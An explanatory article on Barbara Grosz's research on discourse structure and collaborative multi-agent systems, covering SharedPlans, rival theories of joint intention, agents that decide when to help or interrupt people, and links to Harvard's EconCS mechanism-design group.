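# Barbara Grosz's research on collaborative multi-agent systems and its ties to Harvard's EconCS group

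## How Grosz came to study teamwork, and what the problem is

Barbara Grosz is a computer scientist who studies how computer systems can converse with people and work as members of a team. She became a professor at Harvard University in 1986 and has been emerita since 2024. Her research belongs to the study of multi-agent systems. An agent is a person or a computer system that observes, decides and acts, and a multi-agent system is any setting in which several agents affect one another, such as robots in a warehouse, bidders at an auction or doctors who share a patient. Grosz and her co-authors designed agents that pursue a goal together, while Harvard's EconCS group, founded by the computer scientist David Parkes, designs rules for agents that each pursue their own goals.

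### From dialogue to shared purpose

Grosz came to study teamwork through her work on language. She took her first post at SRI, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, in 1973, according to her curriculum vitae. *Progress in Speech Understanding Research at SRI* (Walker, 1975) describes a system that a team there was building to hold a conversation with a human operator about one particular task. Grosz worked on the part of the system that dealt with context. In *Smart Enough to Talk With Us?* (2018), a lecture for a lifetime achievement award, she recalled that everyone building speech systems at the time knew that context mattered, but nobody had worked out how to put it into a program.

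She began by collecting typed conversations in which an expert told an apprentice how to assemble a piece of equipment. The two sat in separate rooms, and the apprentice believed that the expert was a computer. In one exchange, the expert tells the apprentice to loosen two setscrews and pull off a flywheel. The wheel sticks, so the expert recommends a tool called a wheelpuller and then says to loosen "the screw in the center". The only screws mentioned so far are the two setscrews, but the apprentice understands that the expert means a screw on the wheelpuller, because they have finished with the setscrews and moved on to that tool. Another expert starts by telling the apprentice to assemble an air compressor and half an hour later says "Plug it in", although nobody has named the compressor in between.

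A program that looks for the last matching noun gets both cases wrong. Grosz concluded that a conversation about a task is made up of segments that follow the task's structure, and is neither a string of sentences nor a series of questions and answers.

She soon turned this into a mechanism in *Establishing Context in Task-Oriented Dialogs* (Deutsch 1975), which she published under an earlier surname. It divided the system's knowledge into "focus spaces", each holding only the objects that mattered to one subtask, and arranged them in the same hierarchy as the subtasks. To work out what "the box-end wrench" meant, the system would look first in the current space, then ahead to the next steps of the task, then back up the hierarchy. The full text, in the Association for Computational Linguistics' *Proceedings 13th Annual Meeting* (1975), includes an example in which the apprentice mentions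 "the nuts" before anyone else has. No nuts are in focus, so the search moves forward in the task and finds them in the step where the apprentice bolts down the pump. The search inside focus spaces ran on a computer, but the connection to the model of the task was still only a design.

Repairing a compressor is an unusually orderly reason to talk, and it was fair to wonder whether the finding would hold for anything else. Grosz and Sidner, in *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (1986), gave a general theory. Candace Sidner, then at BBN Laboratories, had worked on how hearers recognise a speaker's intentions. The two replaced "task" with "intention", since people also talk in order to persuade, explain or identify something, and they separated three things that earlier accounts had run together:

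- The linguistic structure is the sequence of utterances, grouped into segments.
- The intentional structure is the set of purposes behind the segments, and the relations between those purposes.
- The attentional state is a record of what is in focus at each moment.

No finite list can cover the purposes people may have in talking, so Grosz and Sidner built the theory on two relations between purposes. One purpose dominates another when achieving the second is meant to be part of achieving the first. One purpose precedes another when it has to be achieved first. Removing the flywheel dominates loosening the setscrews, and loosening the setscrews precedes pulling off the wheel. These relations determine how the attentional state changes, which works as a stack. When a new segment serves the purpose of the current one, the new segment's focus space goes on top. When that segment ends, its space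 comes off, and the objects in it stop being candidates for "it" or "the screw". So by the time the expert mentions a screw, the setscrews are no longer candidates.

Grosz and Sidner also applied the scheme to a short essay on the dangers of the movies, which they divided into eight segments. The essay's purpose, to convince readers that parents and teachers should limit children's moviegoing, is stated outright only in the last sentence. They had less evidence that people hear the same segments. They knew of no psychological studies of the question and could report only that a colleague's subjects had divided a set of dialogues in roughly the same way, with disagreements at the boundaries.

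The theory held that a conversation's structure depends on the purposes behind it, but it left open how a system could work out those purposes, which belong to more than one party. Grosz had already written in *Utterance and Objective* (1980) that communicating in natural language requires, among other things, the ability to reason about the beliefs, goals and plans of several agents. The available methods came from research on planning by a single agent, and researchers had mostly applied them to single utterances or pairs of utterances. In one example from that research, a speaker remarks that a rhubarb plant has holes, and then that it is covered with little bugs. Both remarks are attempts to get the listener to do something about the bugs, and a listener who takes them only as statements of fact misses that purpose.

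As Grosz tells it, she and Sidner tried to extend the single-agent methods to whole dialogues and failed, because adding up individual plans did not give them the intentional structure they needed. To understand what a partner says, a system must know what it and the partner are trying to do together, and there was no definition of acting together that a computer could use. In 1990 they published a first definition, called SharedPlans, for two agents. Grosz and Sarit Kraus generalized it to groups of any size in 1996.

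Several planning researchers told Grosz and Sidner to simply think harder, and some of them later built their own theories of teamwork. Levesque, from a rival school, reached a similar conclusion to Grosz and Sidner's using the same kind of data. *Task-Oriented Dialogues As A Consequence Of Joint Activity* argued that plan-based theories could not by themselves explain even simple task dialogues. It explained the speakers' constant confirmations and requests for clarification as a result of their intention to do the task together.

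### Coordination and collaboration

Theories of teamwork depend on a few terms that have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech. A belief is something an agent takes to be true, though it may be false. An intention is a commitment, so an agent can want two incompatible things but cannot intend both. Once it intends something, it has to find a way to do it, and look for another if the first fails. A group has a mutual belief when everyone in it holds the belief, believes that the others hold it, believes that the others believe this, and so on. The later layers matter in practice. Suppose two cooks, Phil and Betsy, both believe that Betsy is making dessert, but Phil suspects she never got his message. He buys a cake to be safe, and they end up with two desserts.

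These terms distinguish coordination from collaboration. Two drivers who reach a junction at the same time only need to coordinate. Each wants to get through without a crash, and a rule of the road settles who goes first, but neither cares whether the other gets home. Phil and Betsy, who are making dinner together, are collaborating. They have agreed on a menu and on who cooks what, and each is committed to the whole dinner as well as to their own part.

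The two cases can look alike from outside until something goes wrong. If one car stalls, the other driver may steer around it and drive on. If Phil's main course burns, he has to tell Betsy and make something else that goes with her appetizer, and she has a reason to help him. Even before anything goes wrong, Phil should not take a pan that he knows she needs, and if he is going to the shop he should at least consider buying her ingredients. Grosz made the same distinction for hired help. A contractor paid to scrape a homeowner's house has no duty to pick up the paint, but a friend who has agreed to paint the house with the homeowner has to consider it, though she may decide against it if she came by bicycle.

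### The 1994 address

Grosz made the case for studying collaboration in August 1994, in her presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. She argued that a system's ability to work with partners "cannot be patched on, but must be designed in from the start."

Her central reason came from the dialogue work, but examples from conversation had not persuaded the planning researchers, so she used toy blocks. Two players build a tower of red and blue blocks, one with only blue blocks and the other with only red. Written out separately, the first player's plan is to place blue blocks with gaps between them, and the second player's is to place red blocks with gaps between them. Neither plan makes sense alone, because a block cannot rest on a gap. Putting the two plans side by side still leaves out the players' reliance on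 each other and their commitment to the tower.

Her other reasons concerned what partners have to do as they work together. They usually know different things, so each has to guess what the other believes and be ready to withdraw the guess. They can rarely settle a whole plan in advance, so they plan a little, act, learn something and plan again. They also have to know what to tell each other. Grosz imagined three computer systems helping a user find photographs of Jupiter at the points where a comet was about to strike. One system has the images, another has the orbits and the third does the calculations. If the third system fails, the error message "can't compute" is of little use to the others. They need information about what failed and why so that the group can try another way, and a program can supply that only if it has some representation of what the group is doing. Grosz later gave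 a more everyday example in the Harvard Gazette's *AI evolution*. A word processor that cannot find a file displays "File Not Found" and waits for a click, while a helpful assistant would report the problem and start looking in other folders.

Agents could be designed to collaborate without being programmed to reason about beliefs and intentions. Grosz cited a result by Michael Bender and Donna Slonim about robots that map a network of one-way streets whose junctions all look the same. One robot cannot learn every such map in a reasonable time, even if it can drop a fixed number of pebbles as markers. Two robots can do it without pebbles, because one can catch up with the other. The robots do not negotiate or model each other's minds, because Bender and Slonim worked out how they would cooperate when designing the algorithm.

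Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Barbara J. Grosz's Collaborative Systems*, objected that the address did not clearly support its main argument. The objection has some merit. The blocks example shows that agents need more than individual plans, but it does not show that an engineer could never add the missing part to a finished system.

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 language models on small mazes. Two copies of a model each received a map with about half the cells hidden, and had to talk until they agreed on a route. The researchers also gave both maps to a single copy, to separate the difficulty of combining the maps from the difficulty of working with a partner. Almost every model did worse in a pair than alone. Some of the failures would have been familiar at SRI. In one, an agent gave positions as row and column while its partner read them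 as column and row. Davidson and colleagues quoted Grosz's sentence as the lesson.

Their results also raise a difficulty for the thesis. A single opening message from a stronger model, which set the coordinate system, substantially raised the scores of two weaker ones. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tried another remedy on the same task, having agents send each other a probability for each possible move instead of one proposed move. The language models' stated probabilities were often no more useful than plain proposals. But when the researchers corrected the probabilities, so that a move rated at 70 per cent turned out right about 70 per cent of the time, performance improved consistently across the models they tested. Both remedies are patches, so the strict form of the thesis looks too strong, at least for mazes. A weaker form holds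 up well, namely that being good at solving a problem alone does not make an agent good at solving it with a partner.

### Rules for agents with their own goals

Everything so far assumes that the agents want the same thing. Grosz noted in the address that most existing methods for dividing work among agents assumed instead that each agent looked after itself and had no commitment to the group. Parkes, a specialist in self-interested agents, joined Harvard as an assistant professor in July 2001. His résumé (Parkes, 2026) also lists a doctoral thesis on auctions and a graduate course on "Computational Mechanism Design" that he first taught the following spring. Harvard University's profile page, *David C. Parkes*, credits him with founding EconCS. The group studies mechanism design, the design of rules that can lead self-interested agents to a good joint outcome. The Harvard EconCS Group has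 described its interests as auctions, markets and the use of economic methods inside computer systems, and has since widened them to fields such as political science and public health.

The second-price auction is the standard example. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Ann values a painting at $100, Bob at $80 and Carol at $50, and each bids that amount. Ann wins, pays $80 and is $20 better off. If she bid $90, she would still win and pay $80, and if she bid $70, she would lose the painting to Bob. Bob could win by bidding $110, but he would pay $100 for something worth $80 to him. In general, a bidder with value *v* who faces a highest rival bid of *m* gains *v* − *m* by winning, so winning is worthwhile only when *v* is greater than *m*, and a bid of exactly *v* wins in just those cases. Bidding their true value is therefore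 each bidder's best strategy whatever the others do, provided that the bidders know their own values and do not collude, and the painting goes to the person who values it most.

In a larger auction, with 20 items and bidders who care about combinations, there are more than a million possible bundles to value, and a rule that rewards honesty in theory may require more calculation than any computer can finish in time. The Harvard EconCS Group has called this conflict between game-theoretic and computational constraints a central challenge. An auction also doesn't change the agents' motives. Phil and Betsy could use one to decide who cooks the main course, but its rules would give the winner no reason to pick up the other's ingredients.

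## SharedPlans: what a group must believe and intend to act together

### From one planner to two

The theory of SharedPlans deals with the commitments that an auction leaves out. It began with a definition of a single agent's plan by the computer scientist Martha Pollack, who treated a plan as a state of mind and not as a list of steps. As Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, summarized it, an agent has a plan to do an action α when four things are true:

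1. It believes that doing certain smaller actions, β1 to βn, would amount to doing α. These make up a recipe for α.
2. It believes that it can do each of them.
3. It intends to do each of them.
4. It intends to do α by doing them.

A cook who knows the steps for making lasagna has a plan to make it only if he also believes he can do all of them and intends to do so.

In *Plans for Discourse*, Grosz and Sidner adapted the definition to two agents. They made the relevant beliefs mutual and divided the intentions so that each agent intended only its own actions. They also described a SharedPlan in which both agents communicate but only one acts, much like the expert and the apprentice at SRI.

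Three problems appeared when researchers applied this definition to dialogues and more complicated tasks. First, it broke every joint action directly into actions by single agents, so two cooks could split a dinner into a dish each, but the dinner could not include a dessert they made together. Second, it did not commit either partner to the other's success. A clause about acting in order to contribute to the joint action had seemed sufficient only because the original plans had a single level. Third, it did not adequately describe partners who did not yet know the whole recipe. Grosz and Sidner had named a partial SharedPlan but had not specified it in any detail.

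In *Collaborative Plans for Group Activities* (1993), Grosz and Kraus extended the definition to groups and to steps that are themselves joint actions. Their 1996 paper addressed all three problems.

### The 1996 model

In this model a group has a SharedPlan to do something when its members have the following beliefs and intentions:

- They mutually believe that a certain recipe, which may be incomplete, is a way to do it.
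- Each intends that the group do it, and that the others succeed in their parts.
- An individual or a subgroup has a plan for each step that the group has assigned.

Every belief and intention on the list belongs to some individual. Grosz and Kraus wrote the intentions in two forms.

**Int.To(G, α, Ti, Tα, Cα)** means that agent G, at time Ti, intends to do action α at time Tα in context Cα. The context contains the constraints on the action, such as a deadline, and the reason for doing it, such as a larger action it is part of. The agent needs the reason to replan when something goes wrong.

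**Int.Th(G, prop, Ti, Tprop, Cprop)** means that G, at time Ti, intends that the proposition prop be true at time Tprop, in context Cprop.

An agent can have an intention-to only towards its own action, and the intention commits it to working out how to perform that action. If the action is simple enough to need no planning, the agent only has to believe it can do it and be committed to doing it. If the action is complex, the agent needs either a complete plan or a partial plan together with a complete plan for filling in the rest. The plan for filling in the rest can be as simple as calling one's mother for a recipe. Grosz and Kraus required it to be complete because an agent could otherwise have a partial plan to complete its partial plan, and so on forever, without committing itself to anything.

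An agent can have an intention-that about someone else's action. It doesn't directly commit the agent to planning, but it rules out conflicting intentions and can lead the agent to help. Grosz and Kraus gave axioms for it rather than a definition.

They then used these intentions, along with beliefs, to define five kinds of plan:

| Name | Kind of plan | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| FIP | Full individual plan | One agent has a complete recipe and intends to do every step or have someone else do it |
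| PIP | Partial individual plan | One agent has at least a way of finding a recipe, but some steps or intentions are still open |
| FSP | Full SharedPlan | The group has agreed on a recipe, and there is a full plan for every step |
| PSP | Partial SharedPlan | Members intend that the group do the action, but parts of the recipe, the assignments or the smaller plans are still open |
| SP | SharedPlan | The group has an FSP, or a PSP and a full plan for completing it |

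Leaving out agents, times and contexts, the last line is

SP(α) ⇔ FSP(α) or [PSP(α) and FSP(complete the plan for α)].

A group can therefore have a SharedPlan before it knows what it will do, provided its members have agreed on how to decide.

### Kate and Dan make dinner

In the paper's main example, Kate and Dan agree at 5 p.m. on 8 May to cook dinner for two friends at Dan's house between 7 and 9. Kate will make an appetizer in the first half hour, Dan will make lasagna in the second, and they will make dessert together in the last hour. Their recipe consists of these three steps and the constraint that the kitchen be clean. They mutually believe that the recipe will produce dinner, and each intends that they make dinner together.

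Kate's commitment to her own dish is Int.To(Kate, make the appetizer, 17:00, 19:00–19:30, C), where C records that the appetizer is part of the dinner. Dan's commitment to the same dish is Int.Th(Dan, Kate can make the appetizer, 17:00, 19:00–19:30, C′). For the lasagna, Dan has the intention-to and Kate has the intention-that. The dessert is a joint action, so it has its own SharedPlan within the larger one. If they decide on a cake, Dan might chop the nuts and whip the cream, while Kate intends that he be able to and leaves him the mixer when he needs it.

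Kate and Dan don't need to know everything about each other's cooking. For the appetizer, Kate must have a particular recipe in mind, but Dan only has to believe that she has one. He must also believe both that Kate can make the dish and that she thinks she can, since either could be true without the other. A group can have a full SharedPlan even if no member knows the whole recipe.

Suppose Kate thinks of making spinach squares, which need the only lasagna pan. This is a potential intention, an option she has not yet checked against her commitments. When she checks it, she finds that it conflicts with her intention that Dan be able to make lasagna, and she drops it. Her more general intention that they make dinner would not have stopped her, because Dan could have made spaghetti instead. This is why the definition includes an intention about each partner's part as well as one about the whole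 activity.

Kate now settles on mushroom puffs. She has no recipe yet, but she knows she can call her mother or look in a cookbook, so she has a partial plan. Once she has a recipe, each step becomes a potential intention, and she checks it, commits to it and works out how to do it. The plan can also become less complete. If Dan discovers he can't do one of his steps, he and Kate may have to change the recipe.

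This protection covers only the conflicts that partners know about. If Dan's lasagna needs mushrooms and Kate doesn't know it, she may use them all in her puffs. Telling each other every detail would prevent this, but Grosz and Kraus thought it would take far too much communication, and left designers to decide how much agents should share.

Helpful behavior follows from an axiom about intentions-that. If an agent intends that something be true, does not believe it is true, and believes it can do an action that would make it true, it forms a potential intention to do that action. For example, Kate learns that Dan may not be able to cook because he has to collect his child, so she considers collecting the child herself. Another axiom covers indirect help, such as calling someone else who could collect the child.

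Partners also help when nobody is in trouble. In the model, Dan compares his costs for the whole dinner with and without helping Kate, and he considers helping if the saving is large enough relative to the cost of the help. For example, while chopping onions for his sauce, he might chop one more for her puffs. The rule includes only the helper's own costs, and Grosz and Kraus acknowledged that a more charitable agent would also consider its partner's.

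Communication follows in the same way. If Dan's lasagna fails, he still intends that they make dinner, so he considers telling Kate because that might save the meal.

Contracting out a task creates a weaker tie. Suppose Dan gets Tony to make the noodles in exchange for an evening of child care. Dan has to believe that the deal will get Tony to make them, intend to make the deal, and intend that Tony be able to do his part. He might help Tony find somewhere to hang the noodles to dry. But Tony, like the contractor who scrapes the house, doesn't have to care how the rest of the work turns out.

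### Rival accounts

Other theorists of joint action agree with Grosz that a shared plan is more than a set of individual plans, but they disagree about what else it requires. In *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* (2006), Grosz and Hunsberger divided the theories into those that rely on ordinary intentions, of the form "I intend that we do this", and those that need a special kind of intention whose subject is "we".

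The philosopher Michael Bratman belongs to the first camp, and his account is the closest to SharedPlans. He described three features of shared cooperative activity: the participants respond to one another, they are committed to the joint activity, and they are committed to supporting one another. Grosz and Kraus aimed to meet all three conditions and extended the account to people who know less at the start and to tasks with more levels. Bratman's account better suits cooperation that starts spontaneously because it needs no prior agreement, whereas a group in the 1996 model must already have agreed on some procedures for making decisions. Grosz and Kraus also left out the continual monitoring of a partner's movements, which matters when two people carry a table downstairs.

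The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, with José Nunes, proposed the theory of joint intentions. As Grosz and Kraus describe it, team members keep a joint goal until they believe that they have achieved it, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer holds. A member who privately concludes that the goal is achieved or impossible must make this known to the others. Suppose Kate learns that the gas will be off all evening and gives up on dinner. Under joint intentions, she must tell Dan. Under SharedPlans, once she has dropped the plan, she will tell him only if another of her intentions gives her a reason to, such as wanting him to cook with her again.

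Grosz and Kraus defended this as flexibility, since some people do leave without explaining and a designer can build agents of either kind. But it is hard to rely on a partner who may leave silently, and joint intentions better explain why Dan would feel wronged. The strength of SharedPlans is in explaining what happens before anything fails, including how partners choose a recipe, divide the work and help each other. Cohen and Levesque treated actions at too high a level to say much about this.

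The philosopher John Searle argued that individual intentions cannot explain collective action. In his view, each participant has a "we-intention", which exists in that person's head but cannot be reduced to anything of the form "I intend". His example is a business school whose graduates believe they can help humanity by pursuing their own selfish interests. In one version, each graduate does so without any agreement with the others. In the other, they first make a pact to help humanity this way. The graduates could behave the same in both versions, but only those with a pact are acting collectively.

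Grosz and Hunsberger replied that the graduates with a pact each have an extra intention, "that we help humanity by each pursuing our own selfish interests." This separates the two cases without a we-intention, but a follower of Searle could answer that the collective element is now hidden in the words "that we help". The formal theory partly supports this answer, because it takes a group's doing an action as a basic notion and treats cooking together as a different type of action from cooking alone. However, the theory also uses recipes, beliefs and individual commitments to explain much of what a group needs in order to do such an action, which is detail that someone building a system could not get from Searle's primitive we-intention.

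Grosz and Kraus agreed with Searle that intentions to do one's own part are not enough for acting together, even when everyone knows about them. They had to add intentions-that, which they did not define in simpler terms. Their claim that individual intentions are enough means that no intention has to belong to the group itself.

### How group decisions bind members

Describing what each partner intends at one moment reveals little about how those intentions may change. Grosz and Hunsberger gave the example of two people who both intend that they make dinner together tonight. If one then settles on Martha's house and the other on Larry's, each has made the plan more definite, but they are no longer planning the same dinner.

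To prevent this, Grosz and Luke Hunsberger added two constraints. Members' intentions about the group's activity must have the same content, and members may change those intentions only in accordance with group decisions. Hunsberger had seen the need for these constraints while building agents to the SharedPlans specification. The theory committed agents to making decisions together, but it didn't explain how a decision would change each agent's intentions.

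The new model filled this gap by adding obligations. Suppose a musician emails her band to propose a concert on Friday, and the band's rule is that everyone must agree. Once they all accept, each must intend that the band play. If they then decide that Bob will drive the van, Bob must intend to drive it and the others must intend that he be able to. If they give a job to two members, those two must intend that they do it together, and only they can then decide how. The model doesn't specify how a group decides, so the group could vote, follow a leader or hold an auction.

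These rules bring SharedPlans closer to rival theories. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert had argued that people who share an intention have obligations to each other and can't cancel it alone, and the 2006 model includes both points. A member who quietly changes her mind, as the 1996 version allowed, now breaks a rule of collaboration.

Grosz and Hunsberger's model resolves part of the long debate over collective intentions, though they wrote that it resolves the whole debate. Gilbert also held that a group could share an intention that none of its members personally has. They set this claim aside because it did not fit their idea of collective intention, which excludes the claim by definition without refuting it. Their solution also relies on obligations, which are social facts rather than intentions. The theory therefore needs no intentions beyond those of individuals, but it does need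 rules about who may change them.

### From specification to working teams

Grosz and Kraus acknowledged several limits of the 1996 model. It required an agent to believe that it could do whatever it intended, which they called too strong because people often intend things they may fail at. They wanted to use probabilities but had not found a suitable way to compute with them, and later researchers took up the problem. They had also not proved that their logic was sound, meaning that everything it can derive is true under its intended interpretation, and complete, meaning that it can derive everything true under that interpretation. They intended the definitions as a specification for designers, not as a program to run, so designers still had to supply the procedures for choosing recipes, settling conflicts and reaching agreement.

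Some system builders found the theory of joint intentions easier to implement than SharedPlans. Nick Jennings turned a refined version of it into rules for a system that managed electricity transport. His experiments suggested that agents wasted less work if they told the group when they could not do their part.

Milind Tambe combined the two theories in STEAM, a system for building teams of agents, which he described in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*. When a step needs the whole team, STEAM has the members agree on it and form a joint intention to do it. They form further joint intentions for the smaller steps, which produces a hierarchy much like a SharedPlan. If a step becomes unachievable, they form a joint intention to replan. Tambe used SharedPlans to analyze this design and in one case borrowed from it directly. According to Grosz and Hunsberger, STEAM took from SharedPlans the requirement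 that agents commit to choosing recipes and assigning the steps. STEAM also calculates when a message is worth sending, which neither theory had worked out.

STEAM is good evidence that engineers found SharedPlans useful, but weaker evidence that the theory's particular definitions were right, because Tambe built his hierarchy from the rival theory's parts. Grosz and Hunsberger criticized STEAM and Jennings's system for handling each type of group decision separately. They proposed a design with one component to manage all group decisions and another to update the agent's intentions afterwards.

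### Human-AI teams in 2026

Recent work uses SharedPlans mostly as background. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) studied how people and AI agents keep a common basis for action when they work at different times through shared files. Drawing on two teams and their own experience, they concluded that access to the same information is not enough. The text of a plan in a repository can stay the same while its meaning changes as the work progresses.

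They accurately cite the 1996 paper as an early attempt to formalize collaborative plans and commitments. They also group it with computational versions of "shared mental models", the compatible understandings of a task that help a team coordinate, and remark that such approaches often assume specific tasks, known teams and partners who coordinate at the same time. This is only partly true of SharedPlans. The model is not tied to any task, and it covers plans that are incomplete or that fail as the work goes on. But it does define a plan for a named group, and it requires the members to hold their mutual beliefs at the same moment, which is hard for people and agents who rarely work at the same time.

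The bigger omission is intentions. Agents can understand a task in compatible ways without being committed to each other's success. A file in a repository can store a recipe and a list of who does what, but it can't make an agent avoid taking a resource that its partner needs. Lindley and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that giving agents context files raised computing costs without generally improving their success. SharedPlans suggests this may be because the files supply only part of what a team needs, though the research did not test that explanation.

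They also cite evidence that language models do less than people to check for mutual understanding with their partners, and often seem to presume it. In the terms of the 1996 model, such an agent acts as if it and its partner held a mutual belief that they have not established. Even with a better record of the plan, the agent would still have to ask whether its partner shares its understanding.

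## Agents that help, interrupt and inform people

In SharedPlans, an agent intends that its partner succeed, so it has a reason to consider helping. Whether a particular act of help is worthwhile depends on what the partner is planning, but each partner may keep the details of its own part private. Grosz and her colleagues at Harvard therefore looked for ways to calculate the value of helping when an agent knows only part of its partner's plan.

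### Helping a partner whose recipe is unknown

In *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2009), an agent assigns a probability to each recipe its partner might be following. In the paper's example, Alice is making the entree for a dinner party and Bob is making the appetizer. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that he has chosen mushroom puffs, and that otherwise he will make a lettuce or tomato salad.

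The agent keeps such guesses in a probabilistic recipe tree, with the whole task at the top and simple actions at the bottom. An "and" node lists steps that are all required, such as the appetizer and the entree. An "or" node lists alternative recipes, each with its probability. The agent calculates the chance of success from the bottom up, multiplying the chances at "and" nodes and averaging them at "or" nodes, weighted by the probability of each recipe. It adds costs at "and" nodes and takes the same kind of weighted average at "or" nodes.

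The tree takes much less space than a full list of the possibilities. If every action has *n* possible recipes of *m* steps each, and the task breaks down through *d* levels, the list has around *n* to the power *m*ᵈ entries, while the tree has around (*nm*)ᵈ nodes. With three recipes of three steps each and two levels, the list has 19,683 entries and the tree has 81 nodes.

The agent decides whether to help by comparing the team's expected result with and without the help. In an invented example, Bob notices that there are no tomatoes in the kitchen. A successful dinner is worth 100 points to him and Alice, and he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her recipe needs tomatoes, in which case the dinner will fail without them. A trip to the market takes 20 points off the result and has an 80 per cent chance of getting tomatoes.

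- If Bob stays, the expected result is 0.5 × 100 = 50.
- If he goes, it is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 70.

So he should go. If he thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that Alice needed tomatoes, he should stay, because staying would be worth 90 points and going 78. Telling Alice may be better still. If telling her takes 5 points off the result and she then chooses a recipe without tomatoes, the expected result is 95 in either case. Kamar and her co-authors gave a similar rule for asking questions. The agent considers each answer it might get, works out how that answer would change its own recipe, and asks the question if the average improvement is greater than the points lost by asking.

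They tested the rules in Colored Trails, a computer game that Grosz, Kraus and others had developed to study decisions. Players cross a board of colored squares, and each move uses a chip of the same color as the square they enter. The chips represent a player's abilities, and the possible paths represent its recipes. In this version, some squares could turn into traps that only one player, the observer, could see. The observer could give its partner chips or warn it about traps, at a cost. Both players worked for a joint score, with 100 points for reaching the main goal and 10 for each smaller goal.

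Each method was tested in 500 simulated games. When the observer knew which chips its partner held, following the rule for giving chips produced significantly higher scores than giving a random chip or never giving any. When it knew little about its partner's chips, the rule did no better than never helping, except at one cost level. Kamar and colleagues wrote that their approach beat fixed rules in every case, which overstates these results. An agent needs to know its partner reasonably well before it gains much from calculating when to help.

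The rules for communicating matched or beat both always warning the partner and never communicating, at every penalty for communicating and level of uncertainty tested. Warning worked best when the observer had a good idea of its partner's chips, and asking worked well when traps were hard to predict. All the players were programs, however, and the rules assumed that partners are truthful and agree on what the team is trying to maximize.

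### Interrupting someone who is busy

People are harder to ask, because a question may interrupt something else they are doing. *Modeling Information Exchange Opportunities for Effective Human-Computer Teamwork* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2013) gives the example of a program that plans shopping stops for a driver on the way home. For most of the trip, the driver drives and the program looks for routes independently. The program could sometimes improve its plan by asking about the road or the shopping, but a driver who gets too many questions may turn it off.

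They modeled such tasks as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that an action will lead from one state to another, and the reward for being in each state. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Solving it means finding a policy, a choice of action for every state, that gives the highest expected total reward.

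Choosing actions becomes very hard when two agents see different things, because the best action for each depends on what the other may have seen and will do. The computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of rounds. Kamar and her co-authors reduced it by taking advantage of how seldom the partners interact. In a task they called nearly decomposable, the team's reward is the sum of the partners' separate rewards, R(s₁, s₂) = R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂), and each partner's actions affect only its own part of the task, except when the two act jointly, such as by asking and answering a question.

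Their algorithm therefore focuses on when the partners should act jointly. In a ten-round game with one kind of joint action, each round is either separate or joint, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 schedules. For each schedule, the algorithm finds one partner's best moves as if that partner were alone. It then picks the schedule, and the other partner's moves, that give the highest combined reward. The running time still grows exponentially, but this is a large saving, since 2¹⁰²⁴ has 309 digits. To achieve this, the algorithm assumes that both partners see the same things, which is often false when one of them is a person.

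To find out when people accept interruptions, the researchers had 26 participants play 25 to 35 games each with a computer agent. Each player chased its own moving goal around a board for ten rounds. The participant could always see both goals, but the agent saw its own only at the start. Once per game the agent could interrupt to ask where its goal was, and if the participant agreed, both lost a move. Participants' pay depended on their performance, and the game counted only the pair's combined score. The researchers told participants that their partner was a computer in 540 games and a person in 228, although it was always the computer. Harvard's ethics committee had approved the deception.

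The table gives the percentage of interruptions that participants accepted in rounds 3, 5 and 7.

| Effect on the pair's score | Partner described as a computer | Partner described as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 1.5 | 16, 16, 41 | 0, 11, 44 |
| Gain of 1 | 27, 70, 81 | 72, 94, 100 |
| Gain of 3.5 | 91, 97, 79 | 91, 94, 88 |
| Gain of 6 | 91, 95, 95 | 100, 88, 100 |

The benefit to the pair had the most influence on whether participants accepted an interruption. When that benefit was small, they were significantly more likely to accept if they thought a person was asking. They also gave extra weight to their own task. The effect on it predicted their answers better than the effect on the agent's task, even though only the sum of the two counted. Late in the game, when interruptions disrupted their own task less, participants accepted more of them, including ones that hurt the pair.

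Kamar and colleagues suggested that people may overvalue tasks assigned to them or may distrust computers, citing a study by Arlette van Wissen and colleagues for the second explanation. But Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, summarized that study as finding that people in negotiations trust computer agents as much as they trust other people, yet treat the agents less fairly. If so, unfairness may explain the lower acceptance rates better than distrust does, though the experiment did not test the two explanations against each other.

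A simple rule, that people accept whenever the pair gains, predicted the participants' answers correctly 82 per cent of the time. The best model the researchers trained on those answers reached 88 per cent. The participants therefore mostly acted sensibly, and some of their errors were regular enough for an agent to learn.

### Informing a team that has no written plan

Both methods need a model of the task, such as a list of possible recipes. Ofra Amir, Grosz and Krzysztof Gajos studied teams that have no such model, including those that care for children with complex medical conditions. *Personalized Change Awareness* describes complex health-care teams as having no strict hierarchy, with members who work mostly on their own, on different schedules and over a long time. They may agree on broad goals for a patient without writing a detailed plan. A decision about one condition can still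 restrict the treatment of another, so members need to hear about some of each other's actions, but hearing about all of them would be overwhelming.

Amir, Grosz and Gajos (2016), in *Mutual Influence Potential Networks*, proposed using a team's activity to learn what each member needs to know. The network has a node for each person and for each thing the team works on, such as a paragraph in a grant proposal. If Alice edits paragraph 3, deletes paragraph 4 and adds paragraph 5 in one session, the program strengthens her links to all three and the links among them. Links that a session does not renew can weaken, so older activity counts for less.

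When Alice returns, the program scores each change that her colleagues have made since her last visit:

score = α × importance + β₁ × closeness to Alice + β₂ × closeness to what she is working on now

Importance is the total strength of an object's links. Closeness depends on how many neighbors two nodes share, and a shared neighbor counts for less if it is linked to almost everything. The program shows her only the highest-scoring changes. These can include a paragraph she has never worked on, if others often edit it together with one of hers.

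The researchers first tested this by simulating five programs that colored the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same color. The network was not given the connections and had to infer them from which points the programs changed together. When it could recommend three changes at a time and was given the point a program was about to work on, 40 per cent of its recommendations were relevant in the first 15 rounds and 69 per cent after that. It did better than choosing changes at random, by recency or by how often the point had changed.

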